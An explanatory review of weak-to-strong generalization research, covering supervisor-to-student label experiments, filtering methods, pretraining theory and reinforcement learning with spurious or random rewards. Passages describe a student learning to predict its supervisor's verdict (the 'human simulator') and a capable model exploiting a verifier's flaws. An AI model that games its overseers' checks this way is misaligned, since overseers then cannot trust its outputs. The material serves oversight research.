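Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from stronger weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to low-rank changes in the weights, didn't help at any rank they tried, and neither did a loss designed for noisy labels. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students imitate their supervisors less early in training, but didn't make the students more accurate in the end. These were preliminary tests without careful tuning.

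One likely reason is that a weak model's errors partly follow patterns, so a student doesn't have to learn each one as a separate exception, unlike the random wrong answers in the addition experiments. Burns and colleagues offer another explanation. Their students were already bad at imitating weak labels, so regularization might matter more for students that can fit the labels well.

An added term in the loss, which rewards confidence in the student's own answers, did help. In effect, it replaces the weak label with the mixture

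(1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer,

where the student's answer is rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 10% and the student leans towards "yes". The new target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775, so training now supports the student's answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It strengthens whatever answer the student already leans towards, so it helps when pretraining is a better guide than the supervisor.

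For the reward model, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, and adding the unrealistic stopping rule based on correct labels brought it to 30–40%. A chain of intermediate models, each supervising the next larger one, also improved results in chess, but helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on the reward-model data.

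Weak labels can also improve a student's internal features more than its answers. On some of the language tasks, a linear layer trained with correct labels on the original model's features reached 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. When Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a linear layer with correct ones, accuracy was 78%. The weak labels had therefore made the intended answer easier to extract from the features, although extracting it still required some correct labels.

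### Equally accurate labels with different mistakes

Burns and colleagues tested how the structure of the errors matters by training only linear layers on features from a medium-sized language model to answer science questions. The supervisor could use only the first k features, while the student could use all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor and copied many of its mistakes.

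They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy. This time the student was substantially more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as this supervisor had been before the flips. It had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the inheritance formula for linear students predicts.

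For fine-tuned language models, they compared real weak labels with five artificial sets that had the same error rate. In each set, they started from correct labels and flipped those of

- random questions,
- the longest prompts,
- the shortest prompts,
- the questions on which a large model trained on correct labels was least confident, or
- the questions on which that model was most confidently correct.

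PGR varied widely between these sets, and so did how quickly students learned the errors. With a real weak supervisor, students often improved for a while before they learned its errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. Early stopping therefore has to happen sooner when the errors follow a simple rule, even if they are no more frequent.

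### Putting the weak label in the prompt

In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor trivial to imitate. They added the supervisor's verdict on the proposed answer, "correct" or "incorrect", to every prompt and asked the student for its own verdict. The student could fit its training labels by repeating the supervisor's word.

| Training method | PGR with the original prompts | PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
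|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the confidence term | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The questions, the supervisor's mistakes and the student's pretraining were the same as before, so the student could still have used what it had learned about the subject. But the label had become easier to predict without that knowledge. The original gain therefore depended on the supervisor's answers being harder to imitate than the task was to do. This is strong evidence against the idea that fine-tuning favors correct answers whenever a model already has the knowledge to find them.

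The test doesn't perfectly isolate ease of imitation, because the added sentence also presents the weak label as someone's opinion, and pretrained models may tend to agree with opinions in their prompts. Presenting the weak label as a meaningless code instead would separate the two effects. The confidence term probably failed because the student had learned to copy before the term reached its full strength, and from then on the term reinforced the copied answers.

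A real supervisor rarely writes its verdict next to the question, but as models get better at predicting people, a student may be able to predict the verdict from the question alone. A student that does this is the human simulator from the diamond example, and the experiment is a reason to expect gradient descent to produce one when predicting the supervisor is easy enough to learn.

### What newer students gain from weak labels

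Later experiments show that PGR can make weak labels look more useful than they are. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, repeated the experiment with two families of open models, OLMo2 and Qwen3. The smallest model in each family labeled multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations for the larger ones. The table gives accuracies in percent:

| Student | Supervisor | Student before training | After weak labels | After filtered weak labels | After correct labels |
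|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 7 billion weights | 43.1 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2, 13 billion weights | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 52.6 | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion weights | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

By the definition above, the largest OLMo2 student has a PGR of 83%. But its PGR would have been 81% before training on any weak labels, because it was already far better than its supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure the gain from the student's own starting point. By that measure, weak labels gave the largest OLMo2 student only 12% of the improvement that correct labels gave, compared with 87% for the largest Qwen3 student.

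This matters less for the language tasks in the 2023 experiments, where most models did poorly before fine-tuning. But in chess, fine-tuning made some large students with much weaker supervisors less accurate.

The filtered labels in the table come from a small network that uses the supervisor's internal state to estimate whether its answer is correct. The student trains only on the labels with the highest estimates. On these questions, 98% of the selected labels were right, and in six of eight comparisons, students trained on them did at least as well as students trained on correct labels, within statistical error. But the small network had learned from correct labels on another set of multiple-choice questions, so the information about which labels to trust came from outside the weak labels. The network became less reliable when the task format changed, such as from multiple choice to chess.

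In mathematics, researchers can filter a supervisor's labels by how consistently it gives them. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, had Llama 3 8B answer each question ten times and kept its most common answer only if it appeared often enough. They then trained a 70-billion-weight student on the remaining answers. Filtering raised PGR from 7% to 99% on grade-school problems and from 36% to 113% on the harder MATH problems. It also improved results with DeepSeek models, though by less on the grade-school problems.

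A PGR above 100% means that the student did better with weak labels than with the official ones. The grade-school figures imply that the ceiling was only about 5.6 percentage points above the supervisor, so small errors in the student's score change PGR a lot. With 1,319 test questions, a typical chance error of 1.1 points in that score changes PGR by about 20 points. The improvement from 7% to 99% is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 99% and 100% is well within chance error.

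Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate but eventually made the students worse. The average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3% of the data. Shi and colleagues recovered some of the discarded questions by having the trained student answer them and applying the same consistency test. This raised PGR further, to 121% on both sets of problems. A consistency filter works well against mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but it doesn't remove mistakes that the supervisor repeats every time.

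### Pretraining as a starting point

If a student's advantage comes from pretraining, it should appear gradually as pretraining proceeds. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. They trained each version to judge which of two replies was more helpful or harmless, using labels from a model with a billion weights. The earliest versions, such as the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat their supervisors. Later versions beat them, and their accuracy eventually leveled off.

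These experiments trained only a linear layer, so a student with poor features would have done badly even with correct labels. The results show when the features become good enough for the student to beat the supervisor, but they don't show that the student filters out the supervisor's mistakes.

The paper's theory treats that question more directly. The intended answer depends on one direction in a d-dimensional space, in a way that simple trends don't reveal. A random starting direction has a correlation of about 1/√d with the intended one, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. With a number of examples proportional to d, a student that starts there makes almost no progress, even with correct labels. If pretraining provides a start close enough to the intended direction, weak labels can move the student closer still. In the long run, the bound on its squared distance from the intent contains the term

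2(φ/μ)²,

where φ limits how much the supervisor's mistakes distort the average gradient and μ is the strength of the pull towards the intent. More training doesn't reduce this term. In simulations, students with a good start quickly passed their supervisors, then slowly drifted back towards the supervisors' level of error.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that pretraining has given the student a subspace of s dimensions that contains the relevant direction, but not the direction itself. The student generates training inputs that lie mostly in that subspace and learns the direction from the weak supervisor. For a suitable class of tasks, it needs on the order of s^(3/2) examples, however many dimensions the full input has. With s = 100, that is about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. At the end of this training, the student has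 also kept most of what it had learned for other tasks, which Awano and Suzuki offer as a justification for stopping early.

The theory explains how a few weak labels can bring out an ability that pretraining has prepared. It doesn't show that the student corrects its supervisor, because the supervisor's errors limit the guaranteed accuracy on the target task. Awano and Suzuki tested the theory only on synthetic data.

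### When the supervisor only gives rewards

In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers and the supervisor scores them. If a program can check the final answer, as in mathematics, the method is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, and the program is the verifier. GRPO, a popular algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of answers to each question and gives each answer the advantage

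(its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58.

Random mistakes by the verifier weaken this signal without reversing it. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The average reward is then 0.9 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, so training still favors right answers. But if the verifier accepts every wrong answer of a certain form, those answers receive an average reward of 1.0, and training favors them over right answers.

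Uzunoğlu and colleagues used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, with weaker models' answers as the labels. The model initially scored 18.9% on AIME, a difficult American school competition. Training on answers from supervisors that scored 4.3% and 10.9% raised its score to 26.0% and 27.2%, respectively, and training on its own answers raised it to 26.8%. Correct answers raised it to between 27.4% and 28.7%, so the supervisor's accuracy hardly mattered. Either the student had filtered out most of the mistakes, or it would have improved with almost any reward.

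### Rewards that ignore the right answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how little the reward needs to depend on the right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-specialized model, using GRPO with five different rewards, then measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
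|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer among 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

The wrong answers in the third row were the model's own most common answers on questions it usually got wrong. Rewarding these answers may still have favored responses that reached a plausible result in an orderly way. The coin flip, however, did not depend on the response. Changing the probability of a reward from 50% to 30%, 70% or 0.1% gave similar gains at different speeds, while a probability of zero produced no change, as expected.

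The results depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, including the reward for wrong answers. OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Llama models usually gained little from spurious rewards, and some got worse. The results also depended on the test questions. On the 2024 AIME, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, while correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards were clearly better, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

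### What a random reward amplifies

A reward assigned by coin flip contains no information about which answers are right. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the advantages this reward produces in GRPO are symmetric around zero, so they favor no direction. If accuracy rises consistently anyway, the training procedure must be strengthening something the student model already does.

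Shao and colleagues identified one such habit, working through a problem in Python code without running it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially did this in 65% of its answers, and spurious rewards raised the share to over 90%. Initially, 60.9% of the answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of the others and 49.4% overall. If all answers had used code and were right 60.9% of the time, overall accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points. That is only about half of the gain from random rewards, so other changes must have contributed.

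One candidate is finishing the answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that up to about 20% of this model's answers on MATH-500 ended in repetition, which can prevent it from giving a result. It also reports that putting a single worked example in the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that raised accuracy by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat such improvements from prompting alone.

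Random rewards can strengthen a model's common behaviors instead of pushing them up and down at random. To explain this, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. When the algorithm takes several steps on the same batch of answers, it stops reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts at 5% reaches the limit at 6%, but a token that starts at 90% never reaches it, because even 100% is only 1.11 times its starting probability. Clipping therefore cuts off increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, so random rewards can favor what the model already tends to do.

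Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They argue that clipping makes the model's answers less varied, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate. Unlike Shao and colleagues, they also report gains from random rewards for Llama and QwQ models. They cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards don't reliably help and can do harm.

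*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports large gains from format and length rewards even without clipping. This doesn't settle the dispute, because these rewards depend on the response, so the model can learn something useful from them that it couldn't learn from rewards assigned by coin flip.

### Memorized test questions

The gains on MATH-500 may also come from questions the model saw in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) investigated this and found, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without leaked questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A random reward may therefore help the model retrieve answers it has memorized, which would explain why the gains were large on MATH-500 and small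 on the 2025 AIME.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers where this retrieval happens and describes a switch from reasoning to memorized answers. However, it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had learned to reason better would also get such questions right, so this criterion assumes part of the paper's conclusion.

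Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle but none of the other tasks. The model almost never used code before or after training, so code can't explain the gain either. The paper attributes such results to how well a model's existing abilities match the task.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the prompts were mathematical. With prompts from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, the model improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC, a mathematics competition. Even when the reward contains no information, the prompts determine which habits the model uses during training.

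### Telling the reward's effect from the student's habits

*Checking the Checkers* considers the cause of these gains an open question, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. But they agree that a strong prior (what the model already tends to do) can outweigh the accuracy of the reward. If random rewards work nearly as well as a verifier's, the improvement isn't evidence that the model learned from the verifier's judgments. A fair test of a reward therefore needs a comparison with random rewards, several model families, and questions newer than the pretraining data.

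The answers a student tends to produce also limit which of a verifier's mistakes it can learn. A reward can only reinforce answers that the student produces, whereas a label can teach it an answer it would never have given. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model too weak to produce answers that fool the verifier can't exploit its mistakes. In one of the studies it reviews, Llama 3.1 8B didn't exploit the reward even after researchers had primed it to do so, unlike Qwen models of similar size. A flaw in a verifier may therefore be harmless with one student but mislead a more capable one that happens to find it.
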